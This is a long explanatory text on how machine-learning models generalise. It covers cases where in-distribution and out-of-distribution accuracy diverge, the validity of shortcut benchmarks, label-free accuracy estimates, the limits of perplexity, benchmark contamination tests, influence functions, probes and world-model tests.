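In a large 2022 study, Wenzel and colleagues found that accuracy on new data rose steadily with in-distribution accuracy on only some datasets. On others, models with nearly the same in-distribution accuracy differed widely on new data, or all the models did badly on it. They found no dataset where higher in-distribution accuracy went with lower accuracy on new data. Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, argue that earlier studies missed this inverse pattern because of the models they compared.

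Their main experiment used Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images in which networks have to detect tumours. The new data come from a different hospital. They took ten networks trained from different random starts and retrained only the last layer of each, with ten new random starts and between one and ten passes through the data, which gave 1,000 classifiers. Among the classifiers built on any one network, those with higher in-distribution accuracy tended to be less accurate on the new hospital's images. The differences came mostly from the number of passes.

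These classifiers covered only a narrow range of in-distribution accuracy. To widen it, Teney and colleagues trained 24 classifiers at a time with a penalty that pushed them to rely on different features. Among these classifiers, OOD accuracy rose with in-distribution accuracy up to a point and then fell. When the researchers plotted only the ordinary classifiers trained for ten passes, with all ten networks on one chart, the decline disappeared and the points formed a vertical line, as they had for Wenzel and colleagues.

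Teney and colleagues tested five more datasets and found inverse relations in four, including Waterbirds and a set of research abstracts from different periods. They used standard training methods for these tests and recorded the accuracy after each pass through the training data, so the pattern does not depend on the special penalty.

A developer who stops training when in-distribution accuracy peaks may discard the version of the model that would do best on new data. Some researchers also select models by in-distribution accuracy, so their studies cannot find exceptions to the linear trend between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on new data. Teney and colleagues cite a study that reported no correlation between the two, but every method in it scored 98–99% on familiar data.

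The paper does not estimate how common inverse relations are. The trade-off is also not fixed by the task, since methods that use extra knowledge about Camelyon17 beat the paper's best classifiers on both kinds of data.

### Wrong labels and full fitting

Memorising wrong labels can also reverse the line, so that networks with higher accuracy on data like their training data have lower accuracy on new data. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 networks to classify satellite images into 30 classes. They chose the training images so that the region of the world partly predicted the class, and in one version they also corrupted each label with 50% probability.

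| Training labels | Training set fitted completely? | Relation between in-distribution and OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Yes | Positive |
| Noisy | Yes | Negative |
| Noisy | No | Positive, but weaker than with clean labels |

The networks in the last row had stopped training early, had stronger regularisation or were narrower. A similar experiment with coloured digits gave a positive relation at low levels of label noise and a negative one at high levels. Label noise reversed the relation only when the training data also contained a shortcut.

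Sanyal and colleagues explain this with a linear classifier that has one reliable feature and many irrelevant ones. To fit a wrong label, the classifier must put weight on irrelevant features, much as the cow classifier used private inputs to store exceptions. These weights do little harm on familiar data, but their small effects add up if the new distribution shifts many of the irrelevant features in the direction that lowers the score.

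For example, suppose an input has a score of 1 in favour of the right answer, and each irrelevant feature has a weight of 0.1. The shift moves each feature against its weight by 0.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. With k such features, the score falls by 0.05k on average, while its standard deviation grows only in proportion to √k. The chance of a wrong answer is about 6% with 10 features, 50% with 20 and 94% with 40.

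More data can make this worse, because a larger dataset with the same noise rate contains more wrong labels to memorise. In simulations with 300 features and 20% label noise, larger training sets raised in-distribution accuracy and lowered OOD accuracy. The effect depends on the direction of the shift. When the shift was nearly at right angles to the classifier's weights, the two accuracies were positively correlated again.

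### How an average can hide a failing group

Even a clear rising line can conceal a group of examples on which better models do worse. Suppose three classifiers of cows and camels rely on the background to different degrees. Of 1,000 photographs from a new country, 800 show the animals on their usual backgrounds and 200 show them on unusual ones. With invented accuracies, the results might be:

| Model | Familiar data | 800 usual photographs | 200 unusual photographs | All 1,000 new photographs |
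|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 70% | 60% | 68.0% |
| B | 90% | 82% | 45% | 74.6% |
| C | 95% | 90% | 30% | 78.0% |

C gets only half as many unusual photographs right as A does. It still looks like the best choice for the new country in the last column, because the larger group outweighs the smaller one in the average.

Here we know the groups in advance. Salaudeen and colleagues developed a method, OODSelect, that searches for such groups without any labels for them. It first records which of many trained models classify each new example correctly. It then gives each example a selection value between 0 and 1, and uses gradient descent to minimise

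corr(in-distribution accuracy, accuracy on the selected examples) + λ(S − Σsⱼ)²

where sⱼ is the selection value of example j, S is the desired number of examples and λ is the strength of the penalty for missing that number. The correlation is across models, after the probit transform.

A search over thousands of examples could find a negative correlation by chance. The researchers therefore used 60% of the models to select the examples, 20% to choose between versions of the selection, and 20% to measure the final correlation. They trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset, whereas earlier studies typically used tens. The table gives the largest subsets they tested that had a correlation of −0.3 or lower. The rank correlation uses only the order of the models, so a few extreme models affect it less.

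| Task | Correlation on all new data | Share of new data in subset | Correlation on subset | Rank correlation on subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormalities in chest X-rays | 0.85 | 77% | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| Toxic online comments | 0.98 | 47% | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Tumours in tissue, one new hospital | 0.80 | 41% | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| Tumours in tissue, another new hospital | 0.99 | 27% | −0.54 | −0.28 |
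| Animals in camera-trap photographs | 0.89 | 25% | −0.40 | −0.54 |

The evidence is strongest for the X-rays and comments, where both measures are negative on a large share of the data. In the third row the rank correlation is positive, so a few unusual models may explain the negative figure beside it. On PACS, a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, the method found a subset containing less than a tenth of the new data.

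Random subsets generally kept the positive correlation. Small subsets of the examples that most models got wrong usually had a correlation near zero, so the selected examples are not simply the hardest ones. The X-ray result also held, though more weakly, when the models used for selection and those used for testing had different kinds of architecture.

Wrong labels in the test data could produce a similar effect, because a more accurate model disagrees with them more often. Comparing the subsets with the hardest examples does not rule this out, but mislabelling is an unlikely explanation for 77% of the X-rays.

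What the selected examples have in common is less clear. In the X-ray subset, 68% of images had one category of abnormality around the lungs, compared with 61% of the full set, a statistically significant but small difference. Subsets of different sizes overlapped more than chance would predict, which suggests some shared structure. Salaudeen and colleagues had language and vision models describe the selected photographs, but the descriptions were not consistent enough to identify that structure.

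### Do common benchmarks contain the shifts they are meant to test?

A benchmark may be a poor test of whether a training method avoids shortcuts if the models that do best on familiar data also do best on the new data, a pattern called accuracy on the line. A theoretical analysis by Salaudeen and others, also from 2025, recommends prioritising datasets without this pattern. Wenzel and colleagues' work suggests instead that a correlation which still holds across the new data as a whole is not spurious. Salaudeen and colleagues reply that both datasets may contain the same bias, such as a link between occupation and gender, so that relying on it looks harmless on average. The disagreement is partly about what a benchmark is for, because one that fairly tests average accuracy in a new hospital can still be a poor test for shortcuts.

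Benchmarks designed to contain shortcuts also have a problem, because they can rank the same training methods differently. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) compared published results for 22 training methods. Last-layer retraining had the best worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds but the second worst on NICO++, a set of photographs with varied backgrounds. Across all the methods, scores on the two benchmarks were negatively correlated.

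Bell and colleagues propose three requirements for a valid benchmark. Ordinary training should do clearly worse on some groups than on others, different methods should get different worst-group scores, and benchmarks with a similar difficulty should rank the methods similarly. They measure the difficulty caused by the shortcut as

K = log(probability under the reweighted model / probability under the ordinary model)

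where each probability is the one that the model gives to the correct labels of the worst group. The reweighted model is the same network trained with more weight on small groups. If K is high, discouraging the shortcut helps a lot, so the shortcut was a large part of the difficulty.

K was 2.39 for CelebA, 1.35 for the chest X-rays of CheXpert and 1.32 for Waterbirds. It was −0.47 for NICO++, so the shortcut does not seem to be the main difficulty there. ImageNetBG, a test of whether classifiers rely on image backgrounds, failed all three requirements. Ordinary training failed on some groups in MultiNLI, but MultiNLI's ranking of methods agreed no better with the rankings from benchmarks of similar difficulty than with those from other benchmarks. An improvement on MultiNLI, such as the one from memorisation-aware training, is therefore weaker evidence that a method prevents reliance on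 shortcuts. One limitation of K is that it requires accurate group labels.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

A user often has plenty of new inputs but no labels for them. Several methods are designed to estimate a model's accuracy from its outputs alone.

One method uses a confidence threshold to estimate accuracy on new data. If a model gets 900 of 1,000 familiar validation examples right, the user picks the threshold that the model's confidence exceeds on exactly 900 of them. If its confidence exceeds the same threshold on 750 of 1,000 new examples, the estimated accuracy is 75%.

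Another method uses agreement between models, or how often two models give the same answer. After the probit transform, agreement on new data often follows a line when plotted against agreement on familiar data, as accuracy does, and the method assumes the two lines are the same. Suppose pairs of models that agree on 90% of familiar examples agree on 74% of new ones, and pairs that agree on 95% of familiar examples agree on 79% of new ones. These figures fit the line from the earlier example with a = 2, so a model with 99% accuracy on familiar data should score about 88% on new data.

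Both methods can fail completely when models have learned the same shortcut. Two networks that have learned last-three parity agree on every four-bit string that begins with 1, and they can be just as confident as before. Both methods would then predict 100% accuracy when the true accuracy is 0%. Unlabelled inputs alone cannot correct this, as in Ben-David and colleagues' impossibility results, so every label-free estimate depends on an assumption about the shift.

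Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ODP-Bench*, tested ten label-free methods on 29 datasets, using 1,444 trained models. For each dataset, they calculated the rank correlation between each method's scores for the models and the models' true accuracies. A correlation of 1 means the method ranks the models perfectly, and they counted a method as effective if its correlation was above 0.7.

| Dataset | Change in the data | Confidence threshold | Agreement | Effective methods out of ten |
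|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Artificial noise, blur and similar | 0.95 | 0.99 | 9 |
| NICO++ | Background | 0.97 | 0.93 | 9 |
| DomainNet | Artistic style | 0.84 | 0.43 | 2 |
| TerraInc | Camera location | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0 |
| Camelyon17 | Hospital | 0.30 | −0.64 | 2 |
| Waterbirds | Unusual background | 0.22 | 0.47 | 1 |
| CelebA | Blond men, rare in training | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0 |
| CheXpert | Ill white women | 0.05 | −0.53 | 1 |

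The methods work well on artificial corruptions, which most earlier studies used to test them. But on Camelyon17 and CheXpert, agreement tended to rank less accurate models higher. A method based on the change in average confidence did the same on CheXpert, with a correlation of −0.75.

The pattern fits Bell and colleagues' measurements. Label-free methods did well on NICO++, where K was low, and badly on Waterbirds, CelebA and CheXpert, the three existing benchmarks with the highest K. However, the two studies set up some of the datasets differently. Yu and colleagues also attribute these failures to shortcuts. In CelebA, for example, models confidently classify blond men as not blond because most blond people in the training data are women. When the researchers split PACS into categories, which lack such a strong shortcut, the methods did not fail.

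The last three rows are a severe test, because the new data consist of a single group in which every example has the same label. One method compares the mix of labels a model predicts with the mix in the validation data. Its correlation on CelebA was −0.92, probably because a model that correctly labels everyone as blond produces a very unusual mix. All these figures measure only how well a method ranks models, so a method that ranks them perfectly could still overestimate every model's accuracy by 20 percentage points.

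### When perplexity favours the less accurate model

The choice of score can change which model looks best, even when the right answers are available. Researchers often compare language models by perplexity, which measures how much probability a model gives to the right answers. Log-perplexity, which training usually minimises, is the average of −log(probability of the right answer), so lower is better.

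In *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) analyse a model that answers yes-or-no questions with the same confidence c every time. If its accuracy is a, its log-perplexity is

L = −a·log(c) − (1 − a)·log(1 − c)

A model with 60% accuracy and 60% confidence has a log-perplexity of 0.67. One with 80% accuracy and 99% confidence has a log-perplexity of 0.93, so the less accurate model gets the better score. At 99% confidence, a model needs about 86% accuracy to match the first model's score, because each confident mistake raises log-perplexity so much.

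Veličković and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice by training a transformer to compute parity on strings of up to 16 bits. They saved a copy every 100 steps for 5,000 steps and tested the copies on held-out strings of familiar lengths and on strings of 128 bits. On familiar lengths, perplexity predicted accuracy well, with a correlation of −0.94 between log-perplexity and the accuracy score. At 128 bits, the correlation was positive, so copies with better perplexity tended to be less accurate, and the most accurate copy had one of the worst perplexities.

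That copy was also among the most confident, so picking the most confident copy would have worked better here than picking the one with the best perplexity. But ranking by confidence was misleading on CheXpert, so neither measure is a reliable way to choose a model for unfamiliar data. The parity result comes from one small task, and copies saved close together in training are not independent. Perplexity is meant to penalise confident mistakes, which matters to a user who relies on the probabilities. It is a poor substitute for accuracy only when the user wants the model with the most right answers.

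Perplexity can also hide errors in long outputs, because it averages over tokens much as a benchmark averages over groups. Suppose a model copying 1,000 bits gives the right bit a probability of 99.99% at 999 positions and 1% at the remaining one. The copy is wrong, but the log-perplexity is only 0.005, close to the perfect value of 0. Veličković and colleagues prove that such cases must exist for any transformer in a broad class that can confidently copy some string at every length. When the string is long enough, changing one input bit barely affects the model's output, so it copies the changed string incorrectly. They observed the same trend in a small transformer trained to copy and in Gemma 3 4B, a general-purpose language model. As strings of zeros got longer, both models became worse at copying the same string with its last bit changed to 1, while the perplexities of the two strings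 moved closer together.

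## How to find out what a network has learned

A low score can have many causes, and a high one can come from memorisation, a shortcut or a general algorithm. Comparing several scores narrows down the possibilities, and checking which answers are wrong narrows them further. Other methods examine the training data or the network's internal activity.

### Four tests in order

Each test below is meaningful only if the network did well on the ones before it. For example, a network that gets half its training examples wrong will probably fail on changed data too, but that failure isn't evidence that it learned a shortcut.

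| Test | Result | What it suggests | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Training examples | Low accuracy | The network cannot represent the rule, or training has not found it | Wrong labels, too little training, too much regularisation |
| 2. Held-out examples | Low accuracy, despite high training accuracy | Memorisation | A rule that is still developing, or inputs that do not determine the answer |
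| 3. Examples on which a suspected shortcut gives the wrong answer | Accuracy below chance, despite high held-out accuracy | A shortcut | Wrong labels in the new data, or a change in the right answers |
| 4. Larger or longer inputs | Accuracy falls as size grows | A partial rule, or accumulating errors | Untrained positions, limits on the length of the output |
| All four | High accuracy | A general algorithm, at least over the range tested | Leaked test data, or a shortcut that nobody tested |

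When training accuracy is low, making training easier can show whether the network is able to represent the rule. If a network of the same design succeeds when its examples include intermediate steps, as a small transformer did at four-digit multiplication, the original failure came from training. When every training step uses new examples, the first two tests are the same test.

When a network has high training accuracy but low held-out accuracy, training it for longer is worth trying, because the modular addition networks looked like pure memorisers for thousands of passes through the data before they generalised. Memorisation scores identify which answers depend on the network having seen the example, and adding random bits to each answer lets researchers measure how fast the network memorises.

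Accuracy below chance is informative only if the test has enough examples. On yes-or-no questions, random guessing gets 6 or fewer out of 20 right about 6% of the time. With many classes, it is better to count how often the network gives the answer the shortcut predicts, such as "camel" for a cow on sand. A score near chance may also combine a group of examples the network gets right with a group it gets wrong. If the researcher has no particular shortcut in mind, OODSelect can search for such groups.

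To tell whether a network has learned only part of a rule or is accumulating errors, one can give it a correct intermediate state and ask for a single step. If it gets nearly every step right, its failures on long tasks probably come from accumulated errors. If it keeps failing on the same kind of step, the rule is probably incomplete. It also helps to compare inputs of equal length that require different steps. For example, 4,998 + 5,001 needs no carries, whereas 4,999 + 5,001 needs one at every digit.

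The three predictors from the four-bit example give these results. For the held-out test, we leave out each training string in turn and test on it.

| Predictor | Training strings | Left-out strings | Strings that begin with 1 | All five-bit strings | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full parity | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% or 50% | General algorithm, at least for four bits |
| Last-three parity | 100% | 100% | 0% | 50% | Shortcut |
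| Lookup table | 100% | 50% | 50% | 50% | Memorisation |

Tests on four-bit strings can't distinguish a predictor that computes the parity of the whole string from one that computes the parity of only the first four bits. On five-bit strings, the first is always right, while the second is wrong whenever the fifth bit is 1.

The heuristic that counted up to two ones and otherwise used last-three parity scored 50% on strings that begin with 1, the same as the lookup table. But it scored 100% on the left-out strings, and it failed on strings with three or more ones, while the table failed on every odd string.

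### Fresh benchmarks

Language models train on so much web text that a published test may be in their training data. GSM8k, a set of school maths word problems, has been public since 2021. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, had people write GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems in the same style, and compared models' accuracy on the two sets.

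The comparison is fair only if the new problems are equally hard, so the researchers matched the number of solution steps and the size of the answers. When people saw four old problems and one new one, they picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones. Two language models that could not have trained on GSM8k also did about equally well on both sets.

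Some models' accuracy was up to 8% lower on the new problems, and the Phi and Mistral families had a gap at almost every size. The frontier models of 2024 had little or none. Models that gave the text of GSM8k a higher probability tended to have larger gaps, but the squared rank correlation was only 0.36, so leaked questions are probably not the whole explanation. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some developers may have collected similar training problems, or chosen between versions of a model by their GSM8k scores. Phi-2's accuracy was 6% lower on the new problems, but it still solved more than half of them, so a gap doesn't mean that a model only memorises.

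Later work has applied the same idea to MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports that models score lower on MMLU-CF, a version rebuilt with strict checks for leaks, and that their ranking changes. Scores on a rebuilt test could also fall because its questions are harder, which is why the human comparisons for GSM1k are valuable.

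### Altered questions and altered rules

Changing the names or numbers in an existing question takes less work than writing a new one, and a program can generate a new variant for every test so that none is reused. Researchers pair each original question with a variant and measure the difference in the network's accuracy between the two sets.

One GSM8k problem asks how many pages someone writes in a year by sending a 3-page letter to two friends twice a week. The answer is 3 × 2 × 2 × 52 = 624. If the letter is 37 pages and goes to 18 friends seven times a week, the reasoning is the same, but the answer is 242,424. A model might fail here because it cannot multiply large numbers, even if it never memorised the original problem. Asking it to do the multiplication alone would check for this. Zhang and colleagues point out that changing the numbers also tests only a small part of the problem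 space, because the structure of the problem stays the same.

Paraphrasing a question tests whether a model relies on the exact wording. If it does, its accuracy should fall as the wording moves further from the original. A model that has trained on paraphrases of the question may pass anyway.

A counterfactual rule changes the procedure itself, as in the card game where the picture cards took new values. Suppose a model has to add 27 and 35 in base nine, where the digits run from 0 to 8. The right answer is 63. If the model answers 62, it has probably used the familiar base-ten procedure, so the particular wrong answer is more informative than the score. But an unfamiliar rule is also harder to understand and to follow. A control question can test understanding separately, for example by asking which number follows 18 in base nine. (It is 20.)

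### Testing for leaked questions

The most direct check is to search the training data for the test questions, but most developers do not publish it. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* searched the web instead. It counted an MMLU question as contaminated if a page contained the correct answer and at least 30% of the question's eight-word sequences. But a web page may never have been in a model's training data, and *Excess Separability* (2026) cites evidence that such searches miss paraphrased questions, which still raise scores.

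Other tests need only the model's probabilities. The order of questions in a benchmark is usually arbitrary, so a model that has never seen the file should be no more likely to give the highest probability to the published order than to any other. Without a leak, the published order would get a higher probability than all of 99 random orders only 1 time in 100. This test misses questions that reached the training data one at a time, in another format or as paraphrases.

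*Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) uses a method called CoDeC to detect memorised data. CoDeC adds further examples to the prompt before each question. These examples usually raise the model's confidence in the right answer when the data is unseen, but when the data is memorised they disrupt recall and lower that confidence. The contamination score is the share of questions on which confidence falls.

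A model's high confidence on a test question is weak evidence that the question was in its training data, because models are also confident on easy questions. According to *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026), tests based on likelihood often separate seen and unseen examples poorly in modern language models. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) adds that later training with human feedback can erase the signals these tests rely on.

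*Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) deliberately added a mathematics benchmark to the training data. Contaminated models lost more accuracy than others when their words were sampled more randomly or the solutions were longer. This difference could become a test for leaked benchmarks, but the models had at most 344 million weights, and larger ones may behave differently.

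### Tracing an answer to its training data

Memorisation scores require retraining, which is impractical for a large language model. Influence functions instead use the gradients of the finished model to estimate how leaving out a document would change an answer. The inputs are a prompt, the model's answer and a training document x. The estimated influence is

−∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ)

where θ stands for the weights, f is the log-probability of the answer, L is the loss on the document and H is the curvature of the whole training loss.

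Suppose a network has a single weight, and raising it lowers the document's loss at a rate of 2 and raises the log-probability of the answer at a rate of 3. If the curvature is 4, the influence is −3 × ¼ × (−2) = 1.5. If the curvature is 40, the influence falls to 0.15, because moving the weight would raise the loss on the rest of the training data more steeply.

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, applied this method to two Cohere language models, with 7 and 35 billion weights. For each model, they ranked 5 million training documents by their influence on the answers to 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions. For each question, they then searched the 500 most influential documents.

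These documents contained the answers to 55% of the factual questions for the smaller model and 30% for the larger one. For the mathematical questions, the researchers found the answer only twice with the smaller model and never with the larger one. Answers missing from the sample don't fully explain this, because for 13 of the 20 two-step arithmetic questions, the researchers found answers to individual steps in documents outside the top 500.

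The influential documents for mathematics questions often described a procedure instead. Twenty of the questions asked for the slope of a line through two points. Documents with a formula or code for calculating slopes were among the 100 most influential for 16 of these with the smaller model and all 20 with the larger one. A document that influenced one slope question also tended to influence the others, whereas different factual questions mostly depended on different documents.

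This is good evidence that the models did not answer these questions by retrieving stored solutions. It does not show that they had learned a complete algorithm, because models could also learn heuristics from worked examples and use them to answer many questions. The sample contained only 2.5 billion tokens, so Ruis and colleagues cannot rule out that rare documents outside it had more influence. The calculation also covers only the MLP weights and ignores fine-tuning. In a separate check, retraining without the most influential fine-tuning documents lowered accuracy more than retraining without randomly chosen ones, so the estimates capture a real effect.

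### Reading a network's internal activity

A probe is a small model that predicts some quantity from the internal activity of a trained network. Researchers record the activity on many inputs, train the probe on part of this data, and measure its accuracy on the rest. High accuracy shows that the activity contains information about the quantity, but not that the network uses that information.

Suppose the first layer of a network copies all four bits of the parity example, and later layers compute the parity of the last three. A probe on the first layer can read the leading bit perfectly, even though the network's answer does not depend on that bit. A probe with hidden units could learn to compute the parity of all four bits from that layer, and the user might then wrongly conclude that the network computes it.

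Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing each probe score with a floor and a ceiling. The floor is the best score that simple features of the input allow, and the ceiling is the best score that the full input allows. The result is the share of the gap that the probe recovers:

(probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The main example is Othello, a board game in which placing a disc flips the opponent's discs that it traps in a line. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes Othello-GPT, a transformer with 25 million weights that learned to predict legal moves from lists of moves alone. More than 99% of its predictions are legal. A linear probe for whether each square is black, white or empty scores 74%, compared with 46% expected by chance. Garg found that a predictor that records who placed each disc and ignores all flips scores 80%. The probe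 therefore recovers (0.74 − 0.80)/(1 − 0.80) = −30% of the gap between this baseline and a perfect score, so its result is no evidence that the network tracks flips. When the probe predicts "mine", "theirs" or "empty" instead, it scores 99% and recovers 92% of the gap.

The same check weakened some claims about language models and supported others. Probes predicted a user's age, gender, education and social status from a model's activity with 94–98% accuracy, but a simple classifier scored 92–98% using only the words of the conversation. The evidence was stronger for probes that detect whether a statement is true. After training on comparisons of numbers, these probes scored 97% on Spanish–English translations, while a classifier using only the wording scored 49%.

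A falling probe score can also mislead when the data change. Garg trained transformers to combine the results of several scientific studies, which requires inferring how much the true effects differ between studies. On noisier data, a probe's R² (the share of variation that it accounts for) fell from 0.64 to 0.40. The highest achievable R² also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the probe recovered about the same share of what was achievable, so the lower score doesn't show that the representation failed. The network's answers still got much worse. Its error had been within 3% of an ideal method's and was now more than twice as large, so a network can still represent the information it needs and give poor answers.

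### Changing the activity to see what happens

Causal interventions, such as activation patching, change part of a network's internal activity to test whether the network uses the information there. In the parity example, altering the copy of the leading bit would leave the answer unchanged, which would show that the network does not use that copy.

Researchers adjusted Othello-GPT's activity until the probe's output differed from the real board at a chosen square. The network then predicted moves that were legal on the edited board, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). This is much stronger evidence than the probe score, because the edit changed the network's behaviour as it would if the explanation were correct.

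It is still not evidence that one board representation determines every move. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) compared three sets of moves in games that neither the models nor the probes had seen: the moves legal on the real board, the moves legal on the board a probe read, and the moves to which a model gave more than a small probability. The models' moves matched the probes' boards clearly less well than the probes' boards matched the real ones.

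Interventions can also identify a circuit, such as the one that contained the heuristic neurons for arithmetic. A circuit that accounts for nearly all of a model's average performance can still miss rare cases, which may be the ones that matter after the data shifts. An explanation may even fit the training data perfectly and be useless on other data, as last-three parity would be for a network that computes full parity. Explanations therefore need testing on changed data, as the network does.

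### Separating memorised from shared computation

Curvature measures how sharply the loss rises when the weights move away from their current values. For a single memorised example, curvature is often high in some direction, because a small change to the weights can destroy the stored answer. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, noticed that the curvature in such directions is low when averaged over many examples.

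Suppose the loss on each of 100 memorised examples has a curvature of 100 in its own direction and zero in the other examples' directions. Averaged over all 100 examples, the curvature in each of these directions is only 1. If every example also has a curvature of 10 in a shared direction, the average there is 10. So the directions with low average curvature should contain most of the memorised material.

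The method takes a trained model and a sample of text, with no labels for what the model has memorised. For each weight matrix, it records the activity that enters and the gradients that come back, and uses them to split the matrix into components ordered by average curvature. Merullo and colleagues removed the low-curvature components from three layers of OLMo-2, a language model with 7 billion weights, and measured how much of its performance remained:

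| Task | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with a source text in the prompt | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised passages | 3–16% |

They also trained an image classifier with random labels on 10% of its pictures. After a similar edit, the share of those pictures to which it gave the false label fell from 81.6% to 3.5%, and the share to which it gave the true label rose from 10.5% to 66.5%. Its accuracy on new pictures rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. These figures are good evidence that the edit removed memorised labels and left the general features mostly intact.

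The arithmetic result is harder to interpret. In one word problem, the edited language model wrote the same working as the original model but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. It may have lost memorised sums, or it may have lost precise mechanisms that only a few calculations use. Heuristic neurons that each serve a narrow range of sums would also have low average curvature. The method therefore separates widely used computation from rarely used computation, which is not quite the same as separating rules from memories. The edit also made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text, and the researchers used known memorised passages to choose which layers to edit.

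A related measure is the curvature of the loss with respect to the input. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) found that this curvature could show when an image generator began to memorise, but did not reflect how often the model copied a particular image.

### Testing for an implied world model

A network that predicts sequences well may have learned the process that produces them, or only patterns that happen to predict the next item. The inductive-bias probe in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests which it has learned by examining how the trained network learns something new. Although it is called a probe, it does not read the network's internal activity.

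The user must first propose a world model, which assigns a state to every input. In one test case, a walker starts at the first of five positions and moves right, moves left or stays put. "Right, right, left" and "right, stay, stay" both end at the second position, so they lead to the same state. The researchers then give each state a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tune the network on a small set of labelled sequences. They repeat this with 100 sets of labels.

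If the network has learned the positions, it should extend the labels by position. Two scores measure whether it does. The first is high if the network gives the same label to new sequences that end in the same state, and the second is high if it often gives different labels to sequences that end in different states. Both are needed, because a network that always answers 0 would score perfectly on the first.

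On Othello, a transformer trained on game records scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart, where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. A transformer that started from random weights scored 0.71 and 0.84, so training on the game had not helped. The networks tended to treat different boards alike when those boards allowed the same next moves. These results are compatible with the editing experiments, because a network can use board information to choose a move without basing its answers to new questions on the board.

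In the best-known result, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems, and its predictions of the planets' positions had an R² above 0.9999. In Newton's theory, the masses, relative positions and relative velocities determine how the planets move, but the probe detected only a weak tendency to extrapolate from these quantities. The researchers also fine-tuned the network to predict the force on each planet and searched for a formula that fitted its predictions. In Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance. For five different samples of solar systems, the search returned five different formulas, all of them wrong. One was cos(cos(2.19·m₁)), which does not contain the distance. For a simple model that received the true state, the search returned the correct law every time.

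A poor score rules out only the world model that the user proposed. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) followed up the planetary result and traced part of the failure to the input format. The original network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate tokens, with no indication that neighbouring tokens stood for neighbouring places. When the researchers used continuous coordinates and added noise to the inputs during training, the network learned a different but sensible description of the orbits. When the network had 100 past positions, probes could read the shape of the planet's ellipse with an R² of about 0.998 and the force with an R² of about 0.9. When it had only two, probes read the force more accurately than the ellipse, with an R² of about 0.999 for the force.

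These linear probes do not show that either network would use ellipses or forces on a new task. The network that relied on ellipses also predicted the orbits more accurately, because a fit to many past positions is less sensitive to noise. Liu and colleagues expect a force-based network to do better on data unlike its training data, such as non-elliptical orbits, but they did not test this.
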